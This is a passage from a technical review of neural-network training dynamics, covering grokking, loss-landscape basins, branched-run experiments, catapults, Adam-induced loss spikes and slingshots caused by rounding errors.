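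Tian and colleagues studied the shape of these regions by training pairs of small transformers from different random starts to add modulo 97, then searching for a curved path between the two networks in each pair. They moved one layer at a time toward its counterpart in the other network, adjusting the weights to keep the loss low. The search succeeded in all ten repetitions, with loss on the full addition table below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85% along the paths. They conjecture that all weight settings with loss below 0.0015 on the full table form a single connected region.

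If so, networks that use different Fourier frequencies for addition can still be in the same connected region. But both ends of each path are networks that generalize, so the paths do not test whether a memorizing network can reach a generalizing one without a rise in training loss. The memorizing solutions could form a separate region even if every generalizing solution is connected to every other. Tian and colleagues also found a path using only the training data for a harder task, x^y modulo 97, on which most of their networks memorized. If the networks at both ends of that path memorized, it does not test this either. The missing test is a path between a memorizing network and a generalizing one.

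In one experiment, Tian and colleagues prevented grokking without changing the network, the optimizer or the number of training examples. Because a + b equals b + a, a random split often puts a + b in the training set and b + a in the test set. When they always put both in the same set, the networks memorized the training half and did not generalize within 150,000 epochs. This happened with ten different seeds and splits.

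They interpret this as evidence for misalignment, but their own follow-up suggests a simpler explanation. They counted the share of distinct sums, treating a + b and b + a as one, that had at least one version in the training set:

| Training data | Distinct sums covered | Complete grokking? |
|---|---|---|
| Random 50% of the table | 75% | Yes |
| Random 45% | 70% | Yes |
| Half the table, 60% of mirror pairs kept together | 68% | Yes |
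| Half the table, 70% kept together | 65% | No |
| Random 40% | 64% | No |
| Half the table, all kept together | 50% | No |

Networks grokked when the training set covered at least about two thirds of the distinct sums, however the researchers changed the split. Keeping mirror pairs together therefore acts much like using a smaller training set. This fits the critical amount of data that Varma and colleagues found earlier, if mirror images are counted as partial repeats.

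The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of misalignment. The networks that never generalized still had low training loss and high test loss, so their two regions were also misaligned by the paper's definition. They lacked enough information to learn the rule. Misalignment is close to a restatement of grokking, since any network that fits its training data but not its test data must be in one region and outside the other.

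The theory also makes the less obvious prediction that enough data should bring the regions together and make grokking impossible at any setting. As Tian and colleagues enlarged a data set for x^y, the settings that led to memorization disappeared and more settings led to immediate generalization. But more settings also failed to fit even the training data. Similarly, a direct search for networks with low training loss and high test loss could hardly fit either set at the largest size. The researchers acknowledge that these results may reflect a harder training problem instead of better alignment.

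### Where the explanations conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different uses of the word "basin" and from comparisons between different states.

| Explanation | What plays the part of a basin | States compared | Evidence about a barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a lower LLC (Cullen and colleagues) | The neighbourhood of a solution | Checkpoints before and after generalization | LLC and curvature at each checkpoint |
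| Noise-driven escape (Ersoy and Wiesner) | A valley in the loss plus the weight penalty | Networks that have learned one pattern or two | Escape times and a calculated barrier |
| First-order transition (Rubin and colleagues) | A preferred setting for one hidden unit | Units with and without a useful feature | The distribution of weights at equilibrium |
| Glass relaxation (Zhang and colleagues) | All networks with a given training loss and test accuracy | Memorizing and generalizing networks as groups | No dip in volume between the groups |
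| Misaligned regions (Tian and colleagues) | A connected low-loss region | Pairs of generalizing networks | Curved paths with low loss |

Some of these claims can be true together. A network can move to a solution with a lower LLC inside one connected region, so the basins that Cullen and colleagues describe do not contradict the single region that Tian and colleagues propose. The penalized loss can also have a barrier even if a map of the unpenalized loss shows none.

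Networks trained on their whole data set at every step routinely grok, even though they have no batch noise to push them over a barrier. Noise-driven escape therefore cannot be the general explanation for grokking, though it may still cause some delays in runs with small batches.

Zhang and colleagues also disagree with Tian and colleagues about what causes grokking. Zhang and colleagues blame the optimizer, because WanD nearly eliminated the delay with the same network and data. Tian and colleagues blame the combination of network and data, and treat the optimizer as secondary. Both factors are probably necessary, since a delay occurs only if the network can reach a memorizing solution first and the optimizer is slow to leave it.

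The training runs give the most direct evidence about a barrier. Chan and colleagues describe the training loss as falling steadily through the transition in the earlier glass experiments, and Kumar and Sankaranarayanan found it nearly flat in theirs. Grokking in these small networks therefore does not require a visible rise in training loss. This makes a fixed barrier between separate low-loss regions unlikely, but there could still be a barrier on the straight line between the weights before and after the transition.

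## Branched runs started before grokking

The branching experiments on image classifiers used networks with no known late transition. Lin and Wang ran a version of the sibling test on networks that were about to go through one. They branched 70 grokking runs on three small tasks a total of 239,260 times, always after the network had fitted its training data and before it generalized.

### Changing weight decay for 500 epochs

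Lin and Wang disturbed each branch by briefly changing its weight decay, which they call a pulse. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network normally and save its full training state, including the weights, the optimizer's running averages and the state of the random number generator.
2. Load the state from some point on the plateau, where test accuracy is still at chance, and raise or lower the weight decay for 500 epochs.
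3. Restore the original weight decay and train until the branch first reaches 95% test accuracy, or give up at epoch 40,000.
4. Measure the loss barrier between the branch at that moment and the undisturbed run at the moment it reached 95%.

They started pulses every 25 epochs along the plateau and tried ten strengths at each starting time, raising or lowering the weight decay by 0.05 to 0.25. Every training step used the whole training set, so there was no batch noise, and the pulse was the only intended difference between a branch and its parent.

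| Task | What the network learns | Normal weight decay | Runs | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity matching | Whether two numbers from 0 to 47 are both odd or both even | 5.0 | 30 | 81,190 |
| Sparse parity | Whether three particular bits out of 50 contain an odd number of ones | 1.5 | 24 | 89,750 |
| Modular addition | The sum of two numbers modulo 67 | 2.0 | 16 | 68,320 |

The optimizer, AdamW, shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate (0.001 here) and λ is the weight decay. Over 500 steps, the largest increase in weight decay would shrink the weights by an extra 12% if gradient updates didn't offset it, and the smallest by an extra 2.5%. Both changes are modest but much larger than the single-weight changes at initialization that can make two runs diverge.

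### Scattered responses become ordered

In Lin and Wang's main example, a parity-matching run, the network fitted its training data at epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at epoch 9,625. They launched 3,310 branches from 331 starting times between those two epochs.

For pulses that began before about epoch 5,000, the strength of the pulse had no stable relation to the time the branch took to generalize. A slightly stronger pulse could make a branch generalize early instead of very late. For pulses that began after about epoch 5,000 to 5,500, more weight decay made the branch generalize earlier, less made it generalize later, and stronger pulses had larger effects. Test accuracy was still at chance when this consistent pattern appeared, and it stayed there for thousands of epochs.

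One would expect this if early pulses send the network along different routes and late pulses only change its speed. On a single route, slightly more weight decay should make the network generalize slightly sooner. If each pulse leads to a different route, the time to generalize depends on the route and need not follow the strength of the pulse.

The same change occurred across the 30 parity-matching runs. Lin and Wang scored how closely the shift in generalization time followed a straight line as the pulse got stronger. A score of 0 is the average for randomly shuffled responses, and 1 is a perfect fit. The average score rose over the plateau and approached 1 near its end. The overall size of the weights could not explain this, because it stayed within about 4% of its starting value throughout the plateau and its small changes did not coincide with the changes in ordering.

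The usual signs of hidden progress did not reveal the change either. In the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, the general circuit grew for thousands of epochs before test loss fell. Lin and Wang looked for similar early growth in four parity-matching runs by keeping only the part of the output that follows the parity rule. The loss computed from that part began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss. The branches therefore responded in an orderly way long before the rule was visible in the network's output.

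### When the barriers disappear

The fourth step matters because timing alone does not show where the branches end up. On parity matching, early pulses produced branches separated from the undisturbed run by a clear test-loss barrier. The barrier dropped rapidly toward zero for pulses that began around the time the responses became ordered, though barriers stayed larger for longer with stronger pulses. Later pulses still sped up or slowed generalization but no longer sent the network to a different linear basin.

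Lin and Wang call this canalization, a term the biologist Conrad Waddington introduced in 1942 for how developing organisms become harder to divert from their course. Waddington later pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling down a landscape of valleys. A nudge can send the ball into a different branch where the valley is shallow, but only changes how soon it reaches the bottom where the valley is deep.

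The barrier also fell late on sparse parity, but on modular addition it was already low well before the responses became ordered. A run can therefore settle into a basin before its responses become ordered, so one event can't be used to date the other.

The theory of He and colleagues suggests one reason modular addition might settle sooner. If the starting weights largely determine which frequencies come to dominate each hidden unit, branches that split after the network has fitted its data would tend to form the same circuit. But the theory describes a simplified version of training, and Lin and Wang did not compare the frequencies of their branches. The choice of test loss is another possible explanation.

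### Training loss gives a later date

For the three main tasks, Lin and Wang reported barriers in test loss only. They measured both kinds of barrier in a further experiment, based on a setting from *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Junior, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025). That paper found that networks can grok under a small penalty favouring any property of a general solution, such as having many weights at zero. Lin and Wang used an L1 penalty, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, in a network that added numbers modulo 97, and raised or lowered it by 15% to 75% for 500 steps.

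Increasing the penalty led to earlier generalization, and reducing it led to later generalization. The direction of this effect was clear well before generalization, but its size corresponded to the size of the change in the penalty only close to the onset. The test-loss barrier was near zero for most starting times, while the training-loss barrier fell only for late ones.

Such a disagreement can arise when two networks have learned the same rule but memorized their training examples differently. Suppose both have a loss of 0.2 on the test examples, because they apply the rule imperfectly, and almost zero on the training examples, which they have memorized. Averaging their weights might preserve the rule but destroy the memorized answers. The average would then have a loss of about 0.2 on both sets, so there would be a barrier of about 0.2 on the training data and none on the test data.

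Lin and Wang did not test this explanation. It is a particular concern here because they compared networks at 95% test accuracy, when some memorization may remain. The low barriers on modular addition, the kind of task used in the L1 experiment, may therefore not reflect an early choice of basin. Measuring training loss on those branches could show whether they do.

The parity results have the opposite uncertainty, because test loss can rise along the line between two branches even when training loss stays low. The early test-loss barriers therefore show that the branches had not settled on the same way of generalizing, but they don't show that training loss also rose between them.

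### What the branches say about commitment

On parity matching, the network had still not committed to a basin after it fitted its training data, but it did so before generalization became visible. In the example run, this happened a little over halfway to generalization. That is not early by the standard of the image classifiers in the original branching experiments, where sibling runs became connected by about a fifth of the way through training at the latest.

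However, every line in the experiment joined two networks that had just generalized, so the experiment did not test for a barrier between a network on the plateau and one after grokking. When late branches show no barrier, the network may have been in its final linear basin all along, or it may have been on a fixed route into another one. When early branches show a barrier, they may have entered separate basins, or they may have spread out within a forking region where each stayed connected to the parent. The strong form of early commitment could still be true when late branches show no barrier, but the barriers between siblings are not enough to settle whether it is.

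A barrier on the straight line between two branches also does not prove that they lie in separate connected regions. Tian and colleagues found curved low-loss paths between independent runs, and such paths may well exist between sibling branches too.

The networks were compared when each first reached 95% test accuracy, so "destination" here means their state at that point, not at the end of training. Networks that still differed then could have become connected later, and connected networks could have lost that connection.

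Another possible objection is that late branches have less time to drift apart. To address it, Lin and Wang compared pulses at the onset of ordering with pulses 500 epochs earlier in three parity-matching runs, tracking the direction of each network's movement for several thousand epochs. The branches veered away from the undisturbed run after the earlier pulses but mostly followed it after the later ones. A difference of 500 epochs is too small for lack of time to be the main reason. But the plots showed only two dimensions of the movement, and Lin and Wang defined the onset as the first time at which the branches' timing was orderly. That definition made some contrast between the two groups likely, because branches with orderly timing are more likely to share a route.

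Lin and Wang interpret the late plateau as slow motion along a valley of solutions, as in the theory of Boursier and colleagues. The small barriers between late branches fit that interpretation. But the theory predicts that weight decay gradually shrinks the weights, and in the parity-matching runs their overall size barely changed until test loss began to fall. Lin and Wang suggest that updates from the loss were offsetting the weight decay until then. The theory also assumes very weak weight decay, and the value of 5.0 used in these runs may be too strong.

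### Selected runs and missing branches

Only 177 of the 1,000 parity-matching runs generalized well enough to study, finishing with at least 95% test accuracy. Lin and Wang then required a quick rise in test accuracy and a gap of at least 5,000 epochs between fitting and generalizing. This left 105 runs, of which they used the first 30. For sparse parity, they also excluded runs whose test accuracy dipped during the rise, and kept 24 out of 508. They used all 16 modular addition runs without screening.

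Screening makes the results easier to interpret because each run has a single, well-defined moment of generalization. It also favours runs with a long plateau, which may remain divertible to another basin for longer than typical runs. The parity results show that a network's final basin can remain unsettled long after it has fitted the training data, but they don't show how often this happens. In the unscreened task, the barriers were low early, so the best evidence for late commitment comes from the most heavily selected runs.

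The barrier measurements also leave out branches that did not reach 95% test accuracy by epoch 40,000. Some parity-matching runs had many of these. In these branches, the pulse affected whether the network generalized within the time allowed, which is a bigger difference than which of two general solutions it reached. Leaving them out probably makes early training look more settled than it was.

Rounding errors may account for some of the early scatter. None of the ten pulse strengths was zero, so the experiment does not show how far two branches would drift apart without a deliberate change. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) found that rounding can have a large effect in a transformer with about 12,000 weights. Changing the number of processor threads, which alters only the order in which the computer adds numbers, changed whether the network grokked for 49 of 300 random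 seeds. Moving from a CPU to a GPU changed it for 19 of 100. The overall share of networks that grokked hardly changed. These differences were present from the first step of Ootani's runs, so they do not show that rounding can still change where a network ends up once it is on the plateau. If it can, the outcome at that stage is even less settled than the pulses suggest.

The claim that late branches have a fixed destination also applies only to pulses of the size Lin and Wang tried. A more drastic change can reorganize a network even after it has grokked. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager and colleagues copied a network at epoch 20,000, after it had learned modular addition, and trained the copy for another 30,000 epochs with a different learning rule. The new rule gave every hidden unit in the first layer a training signal of equal size. Test accuracy stayed above 95%, but the computation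 spread to units that the original network had hardly used. They measured how the circuit was distributed but didn't measure the loss barrier, so the copy may have reorganized without leaving its basin.

### Copies that stay alike

Chan and colleagues, whose work on the glass theory came up earlier, also branched runs before grokking, but used a much gentler disturbance and a different measurement. They trained a one-layer transformer on x² + y modulo 67, made copies at epoch 0, 100 or 1,000, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to each copy's weights. They chose a noise level that had no visible effect on accuracy. As the copies trained, the researchers measured the correlation between corresponding weights in each layer, which they call replica correlation, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

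The correlation between copies made at epoch 0 fell while they were fitting the training data, levelled off while they were memorizing, and fell again around the time they generalized. Copies made at epoch 100 or 1,000 stayed almost perfectly correlated for a long time, with only a small decline near the end. The undisturbed networks generalized at about epoch 3,000, so the copies at epoch 1,000 were made well into the plateau.

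Chan and colleagues conclude that a memorizing network is confined to a narrow channel, and that the longer it has trained, the harder it is to divert. They compare this to ageing in glass, whose response to a disturbance depends on how long it has been settling. They take the second fall in correlation to show that alternative solutions become accessible again once the network generalizes.

This agrees with the late part of Lin and Wang's results, but it is weaker evidence about basins, because weights can stay correlated just by not moving far. The networks' weights had already slowed about a hundredfold by epoch 100. Two copies made after that point share nearly all of their weights' history, and this shared history mostly determines the correlation, even if everything they learn afterwards is different.

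If two copies start from the same weight vector of length 100 and each moves 5 units, at right angles to that vector and to the other copy's move, their correlation is still about 0.998. Singh and colleagues approximate the barrier between two minima as one eighth of the squared distance between them times the curvature along the line connecting them. The squared distance here is 50, so with the same correlation, the barrier is a negligible 0.006 or so if the curvature is 0.001, but about 0.6 if the curvature is 0.1.

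A low correlation is also inconclusive. If weight decay shrinks the part that two copies share, their correlation falls even if they are no further apart than before. Networks can also be far apart without a large barrier between them. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained pairs of small language models that were identical until step 200 of 9,536, when one model in each pair received a different piece of text in a single batch. At the end of training, the two models were 44% as far apart as models with different random seeds, but the barrier between them was only 3% as high (0.15 compared with 4.93). Kwok and colleagues found that distance and barrier rose together in their image classifiers but had little or no relation in fine-tuned language models.

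The random swaps that Chan and colleagues used to speed up generalization also lowered the correlation between copies. In each round, they swapped a number of pairs equal to about 1% of the layer's weights, so about 2% of the weights changed. With these swaps and no weight decay, networks generalized at about epoch 650. The researchers take the lower correlation as a sign of wider exploration, though swapping different weights in each copy lowers it directly.

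Chan and colleagues rejected a swap only if it raised the training loss above its value before any training, so an accepted swap could undo almost all of the network's progress in reducing that loss. A change that large could move the network across a loss barrier, so the faster generalization does not rule out a barrier. Interpolating between the swapped and unswapped networks after both had generalized would show whether they had reached different linear basins.

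Comparing weights is even riskier when the networks do not share a starting point. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, Opus and Lu (2026) trained 64 networks from different random seeds to see whether the pattern of similarities between their weights changes when they grok. Before comparing two networks, the researchers had to reorder one network's hidden units to match the other's. Their code moved the weights but left the biases, the constants added to each unit's input, in their old positions, so the "aligned" network computed a different function from the original.

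A check on the method missed the error because it scrambled and restored a network with the same faulty code, so it recovered the original weights perfectly. The numerical precision was also below the standard Opus and Lu had set in advance, so by their own rules the test was inconclusive. Checking that a network gives the same outputs before and after reordering would have caught the mistake. Lin and Wang avoided the problem by comparing branches of the same run, which need no alignment.

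## Loss spikes, catapults and slingshots

In the grokking experiments, branches diverged because researchers disturbed them, but training can also produce large disturbances on its own. A loss spike can take the loss back to the level of random guessing, though the loss usually falls again soon afterwards. Such a jump could carry a network over a loss barrier even without batch noise, so a late spike could mark a change of basin. However, several known causes of spikes would produce them even if there were only one basin.

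### When steps are too long for the curvature

Gradient descent uses the slope at its current position, although the slope changes along the way. In a bowl-shaped loss λq²/2, where q is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature, the slope is λq. A step with learning rate η therefore turns q into

(1 − ηλ)·q

With a learning rate of 0.5 and a curvature of 3, the multiplier is −0.5, so each step overshoots the minimum but ends half as far from it. With a curvature of 5, the multiplier is −1.5, so each step overshoots and ends farther away, and the loss grows 2.25-fold. Steps stop converging when ηλ, the learning rate times the curvature, exceeds 2. A network has a different curvature in each direction, and instability starts in the most curved direction when its curvature exceeds 2/η.

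Crossing this threshold does not always cause a spike. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that under full-batch gradient descent the largest curvature tends to rise to about 2/η and stay there, while the loss keeps falling unevenly. They called this the edge of stability. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured the largest curvature in a one-block transformer trained at 56 learning rates with three seeds. In the 144 runs that did not diverge, it ended a median of 7% above the threshold. The usual explanation is that the growing oscillation pushes the network toward lower curvature, which restores stability. A spike requires a further condition, such as curvature that starts far above the threshold or stays above it for many steps.

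### A catapult in the two-weight valley

In a catapult, the loss rises because the learning rate is too large for the local curvature, and training then settles where the curvature is lower. Farid illustrates this with the two-weight valley, where the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. Each step changes both weights at once:

w₁ → w₁ − η(w₁w₂ − 1)·w₂

w₂ → w₂ − η(w₁w₂ − 1)·w₁

With a learning rate of 0.95, the threshold 2/η is about 2.11. The quantity w₁² + w₂² equals the curvature across the valley on its floor and approximates it nearby. Starting from (1.6, 0.4), gradient descent goes as follows:

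| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Loss | w₁² + w₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.065 | 2.72 |
| 1 | 1.74 | 0.95 | 0.208 | 3.91 |
| 2 | 1.16 | −0.12 | 0.645 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.013 | 2.34 |
| End | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0 | 2.01 |

The loss rises tenfold in two steps, and the network then settles where the curvature is just below the threshold. With very small steps, it would have reached about (1.66, 0.60), where the curvature is 3.12. The barrier between the two end points is only about 0.003, so the catapult moved the network within its original valley, even though the loss at step 2 was above 0.5, the height of the lowest pass to the other branch.

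A run from a slightly different start, (1.6, 0.2), with the same learning rate ends at (−1, −1), on the other branch. Its loss goes from 0.23 to 0.64, 0.78 and 0.45 before falling to zero. The straight line between the end points of the two runs has a barrier of 0.5. Both loss curves spike above the pass, and neither curve shows which run changed branch. In this example the two branches compute the same function.

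### Catapults at the start of training and later

The idea comes from Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*. In their simplest model, a network with one hidden layer of n units and no nonlinearity learns to output zero for a single input. If f is its output and λ measures the curvature, each step changes them exactly as follows:

f → (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n)·f

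λ → λ + (ηf²/n)·(ηλ − 4)

When ηλ is between 2 and 4, the output grows according to the first equation, and the curvature shrinks according to the second because ηλ − 4 is negative. The curvature hardly changes until f² is comparable to n. It then drops quickly, and once it is below 2/η the loss converges.

Learning rates fall into three ranges, which depend on the initial curvature λ₀. Below 2/λ₀, the curvature stays nearly constant early in training. Between 2/λ₀ and a maximum rate, the catapult occurs, and Lewkowycz and colleagues often found the best test accuracy in this range. Above the maximum, training diverges. The maximum is 4/λ₀ in their model and about 12/λ₀ in practical networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and block negative ones.

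A catapult of this kind needs no batch noise, but it happens too early to count against early commitment. The number of steps it takes grows only with the logarithm of the width, and in practical networks it ends within about the first 100 steps. Most of the image classifiers in the branching experiments had not yet committed to a basin by then, so an early catapult could help determine which basin a network commits to.

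Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Catapults in SGD* that the spikes common throughout SGD training are also catapults. They split the training error into components along the directions of the neural tangent kernel, which measures how a training step on one example affects the others. In two five-layer networks trained on 128 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradient descent, the error in the kernel's five strongest directions spiked while the rest kept falling almost steadily. The spike therefore leaves most of the network's progress intact, which explains how the loss can return to its earlier level so quickly.

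Raising the learning rate after each catapult could trigger another, and every catapult shrank the kernel. During spikes in SGD, as during catapults, the error rose in the strongest directions, and the kernel was smaller afterwards.

Zhu and colleagues also connect catapults to feature learning. They measured how well the input changes that most affect a network's output match those that matter in the true function. On one synthetic data set, reducing the batch size from the full 2,000 examples to five raised the match from 0.81 to 0.95 and cut the test loss from 0.74 to 0.42. The two batch sizes in between gave intermediate results.

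Smaller batches produce more catapults and better test performance, but they also add noise at every step, so this trend alone does not show that catapults cause the improvement. Better evidence comes from full-batch training, where test performance also improved with the number of catapults.

A spike that affects a few directions and quickly subsides looks more like movement within one region than an escape from it. But the kernel analysis covers errors in the network's output, not positions in weight space, so it can't confirm that the weights stayed in the same region. If a catapult changes the network's features, averaging the weights from before and after it may produce a network with higher loss than either, even when the loss has returned to its old value.

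### How Adam makes its own spikes

Adam, the optimizer behind most transformers, keeps two running averages for each weight. If g is the current gradient, a step does the following, apart from a correction that matters mainly early in training:

m → β₁m + (1 − β₁)·g

v → β₂v + (1 − β₂)·g²

w → w − η·m/(√v + ε)

The first average, m, smooths the gradient, and the second, v, tracks its typical squared size. Dividing by √v lengthens the steps for weights with small gradients, and the small constant ε keeps the divisor above zero. This can go wrong when gradients stay tiny for a long time. With the common setting β₂ = 0.999, v can fall to a hundredth of its value in about 4,600 steps. A gradient of a given size, if it persists, will then move the weight ten times as far per step as it would have before.

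*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is enough to cause a spike even on the simple quadratic loss θ²/2. Its curvature is 1 everywhere, so ordinary gradient descent converges at any learning rate below 2, but Adam spiked at far lower rates. Averaging the gradients raises the stability threshold by a factor of (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), which is 19 when β₁ is 0.9. Adam should therefore become unstable when η/√v reaches 2 × 19 = 38, and the spikes began at about that value.

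In one run, the instability began at epoch 782. The gradients started to grow, but v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, kept shrinking until epoch 845 because the old average still outweighed the new gradients. v then rose, which shortened the steps and let the loss recover. With β₁ at 0.6 and β₂ at 0.5, v responded quickly enough that the loss oscillated instead of spiking.

The loss θ²/2 has a single minimum, so the optimizer had no other basin to enter. Even a large spike is therefore not evidence of a second basin.

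The same mechanism appears in real networks. Bai and colleagues trained a transformer with about 10 million weights and saw seven loss spikes. Each spike coincided with a sustained period when the curvature along the gradient, adjusted for Adam's step sizes, was above the threshold. The loss of a language model with 187 million weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, also spiked several times when β₂ was 0.999, and less often when β₂ was lower. Many developers of large language models already use 0.95 or less.

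What happens after a spike varies. In a further experiment, a small transformer learned to find particular markers in sequences, using 1,800 sequences for training and 200 for testing. Bai and colleagues identified four types of spike:

| Type | Before the spike | After the spike |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Both losses are falling | Both resume their fall |
| Benign | Training loss is very low, test loss is high | Test loss falls quickly |
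| Malignant | Both losses are low | Training loss falls as normal, test loss stalls |
| Catastrophic | Both losses are low | Neither recovers |

All four types began when the adjusted curvature passed the threshold, so the trigger alone is not enough to predict how a spike will end. Bai and colleagues suggest that spikes may mark moves between basins. Benign and malignant spikes match this idea best, because the network fits its training data before and after the spike but generalizes differently. That difference does not prove that the network changed basins, however, since Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's networks went from failing on unseen examples to mostly succeeding while their training loss stayed flat.

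### Slingshots and rounding errors

For a while, the slingshot was the best candidate for a loss spike that moves a network to a better solution. Vimal Thilak and colleagues described it in 2022, in grokking experiments that used Adam without weight decay. After the networks had fitted their training data, long stretches of almost zero loss alternated with sudden spikes, and test accuracy jumped at the spikes. The network seemed to move from one solution to another that generalized better. Thilak and colleagues related the spikes to the edge of stability.

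More recent work traces slingshots to rounding in the computation of the loss. For a single example, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin by which the right answer's score exceeds the combined score of the wrong ones. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + e^(−m) rounds to exactly 1 once m exceeds about 16.6. At a margin of 17, the gradient should be about −0.00000004 for the right answer and +0.00000004 for the wrong answers together, but the computer returns zero for the right answer and keeps the gradient for the wrong ones. Lucas Prieto and colleagues identified this error in 2025, named it softmax collapse, and found that it can stall grokking.

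Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, explain how the error leads to a spike:

1. The gradients for the different answers no longer cancel, so the average weights of the output layer begin to drift.
2. This drift and the average input to that layer reinforce each other, and both grow exponentially.
3. The growth eventually pushes the margins of some examples back below the rounding threshold, and the missing gradient suddenly returns.
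4. By then Adam's v is tiny, so the returning gradient causes an enormous step.

In one set of experiments, the typical change to an output-layer weight jumped from about 0.00001 to 0.0004 per step, and the loss rose to the level of random guessing.

The best evidence for this account is that computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed the spikes, even though the weights stayed in 32-bit. Forcing the gradients to sum to zero also removed them. Liu and colleagues proved that under cross-entropy the largest curvature approaches zero as the network becomes certain of its training answers, so high curvature is not the cause. In a narrow network with both early and late instabilities, 64-bit arithmetic removed the late spikes but left the early oscillations.

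Slingshots also occur outside arithmetic tasks. They appeared in all 20 CIFAR-10 runs across four network designs, though not in ResNet-18. These runs had no weight decay and used the whole training set at every step. In one image classifier trained with batches of 256, about half the examples still reached the rounding threshold, but no spike followed because the other examples kept supplying gradients, which prevented Adam's steps from becoming too long.

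On modular division, test accuracy rose at each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 steps. Liu and colleagues interpret the spikes as disturbances that let training resume in a different part of the loss landscape. If they are right, a slingshot is a change of basin that helps the network generalize.

The benefit, at least, depends on the setting. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, rewrote the loss calculation to avoid the rounding error, which eliminated slingshots. They could then compare training with and without them:

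| Task | Weight decay | Standard loss, with spikes | Corrected loss, no spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b modulo 31 | Yes | 94% test accuracy on average | 100%, and faster grokking on all five seeds |
| a² + b² modulo 97 | No | One spike cut test accuracy from 61% to 23% | Test accuracy rose to 85% |

Barron and colleagues also explain why spikes could seem helpful in the original experiments. Those networks had no weight decay but used layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size, just before the output layer. Each spike enlarged the weights, and normalization kept this from changing the output. Later steps were then smaller relative to the weights, which had much the same effect as lowering the learning rate. The improvement may have come from this slowdown rather than from the spikes moving the weights to a better solution.

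Networks learned a + b sooner without spikes, so spikes cannot have made them generalize on that task by throwing them out of a memorizing solution. The drop from 61% to 23% is hard to call refinement, but it could come from either a large move within one region or a move into another.

Whether slingshots occur can depend on ε. With weight decay, the margin stops growing at about log(1/ε). For the default ε of 10⁻⁸, this limit is 18.4, just above the rounding threshold of 16.6. For 10⁻⁷ it is 16.1, which is below the threshold, and Barron and colleagues report that training with this setting settles without spikes.

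### Spikes in large pretraining runs

The training loss of large language models also spikes, and developers usually try to remove the spikes rather than study how the network develops after them. When the loss spiked during PaLM's pretraining, Google restarted from an earlier checkpoint and skipped some of the data.

Researchers have proposed several causes of loss spikes. The scores inside attention heads may grow too large, or the output scores may drift. Or gradients in the early layers may stay small for so long that Adam's v shrinks, and then one large gradient causes an oversized step. This last cause resembles the mechanism Bai and colleagues found in their 187-million-weight model. They did not check for it in much larger models because tracking the curvature would take too much computation.

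Slingshots are a less likely explanation. Barron and colleagues note that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training. When Liu and colleagues trained a language model with 110 million weights, only about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero, so the other tokens still supplied enough gradient to keep Adam's averages from collapsing. Computing the loss in higher precision did not reduce this model's output scores. After 100,000 steps, they averaged 498 with a 64-bit loss and 183 with a 32-bit one.

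Farid (November 2026) lists the nature of pretraining spikes as an open problem. The spikes could be catapults, other crossings of the stability threshold, or escapes from a basin. Farid proposes classifying them by the curvature and the direction of the weight updates just before the spike, using training logs and checkpoints that developers have released. This could identify what triggers a spike, but the four types found by Bai and colleagues had the same trigger and very different outcomes, so finding out where the network ends up requires comparing weights.

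A restart like PaLM's comes close to a sibling test, because the abandoned run and its replacement share a checkpoint. If developers let the abandoned run continue until its loss recovered, they could measure the loss barrier between the two runs. A barrier would not prove that the spike separated them, since the runs also saw different data. Developers could find how much of the barrier comes from the data alone by measuring the barrier between two restarts that skip different data and do not spike.

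### Which spikes could be changes of basin

Most of the evidence on spikes comes from loss curves, curvature and test accuracy. Measuring the training-loss barrier between the networks before and after a spike would settle whether the spike moved the network to a different basin, but these results do not include that measurement.

Research on what causes spikes has found ways to prevent them without restarting training, which makes a clean experiment possible. In a small network, Bai and colleagues stopped a spike at its onset by raising ε to 0.1. Switching the loss to 64-bit arithmetic beforehand should prevent a slingshot. Researchers could copy a checkpoint from just before a spike, prevent the spike in one copy, and measure the barrier between the two once both have low loss again. A third copy, with the spike prevented and its weights changed slightly at random, would show whether the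 copies would have separated without a spike. Barriers tend to grow with distance, and a spike moves the weights unusually far, so the before-and-after test also needs a control, such as a stretch of ordinary training that covers the same distance.

The most promising candidates are late spikes after which the network fits its training data as well as before but generalizes differently. These include benign and malignant Adam spikes, and slingshots with a lasting change in test accuracy. Training loss is low before and after these spikes, so a barrier between the two points would be easy to interpret and would count against the strong form of early commitment. A barrier across a slingshot would be weaker evidence about training in general, because a small change in ε or in how the computer calculates the loss can prevent the spike.

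Neutral spikes and brief catapults in a few directions are weaker candidates for a change of basin, though the two-weight valley shows that a spike can move the network to another branch without the switch being visible in the loss curve. Catastrophic spikes take the network out of its low-loss region, but it never reaches another one, so they are training failures rather than changes of basin. The spikes in large pretraining runs could belong to any of these groups.

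## Induction heads and staged development in transformers

In the best-known transition in language model pretraining, the loss falls faster than usual for a while, and the model gets better at using earlier text in its context. Induction heads, the components behind this improvement, form within the first few percent of training. A loss spike may indicate a barrier because the loss rises, but there is no such rise here, so it is unclear whether the model changes basin when the heads form. They also form so early that the model may not have settled on a basin by then.

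### How an induction circuit works

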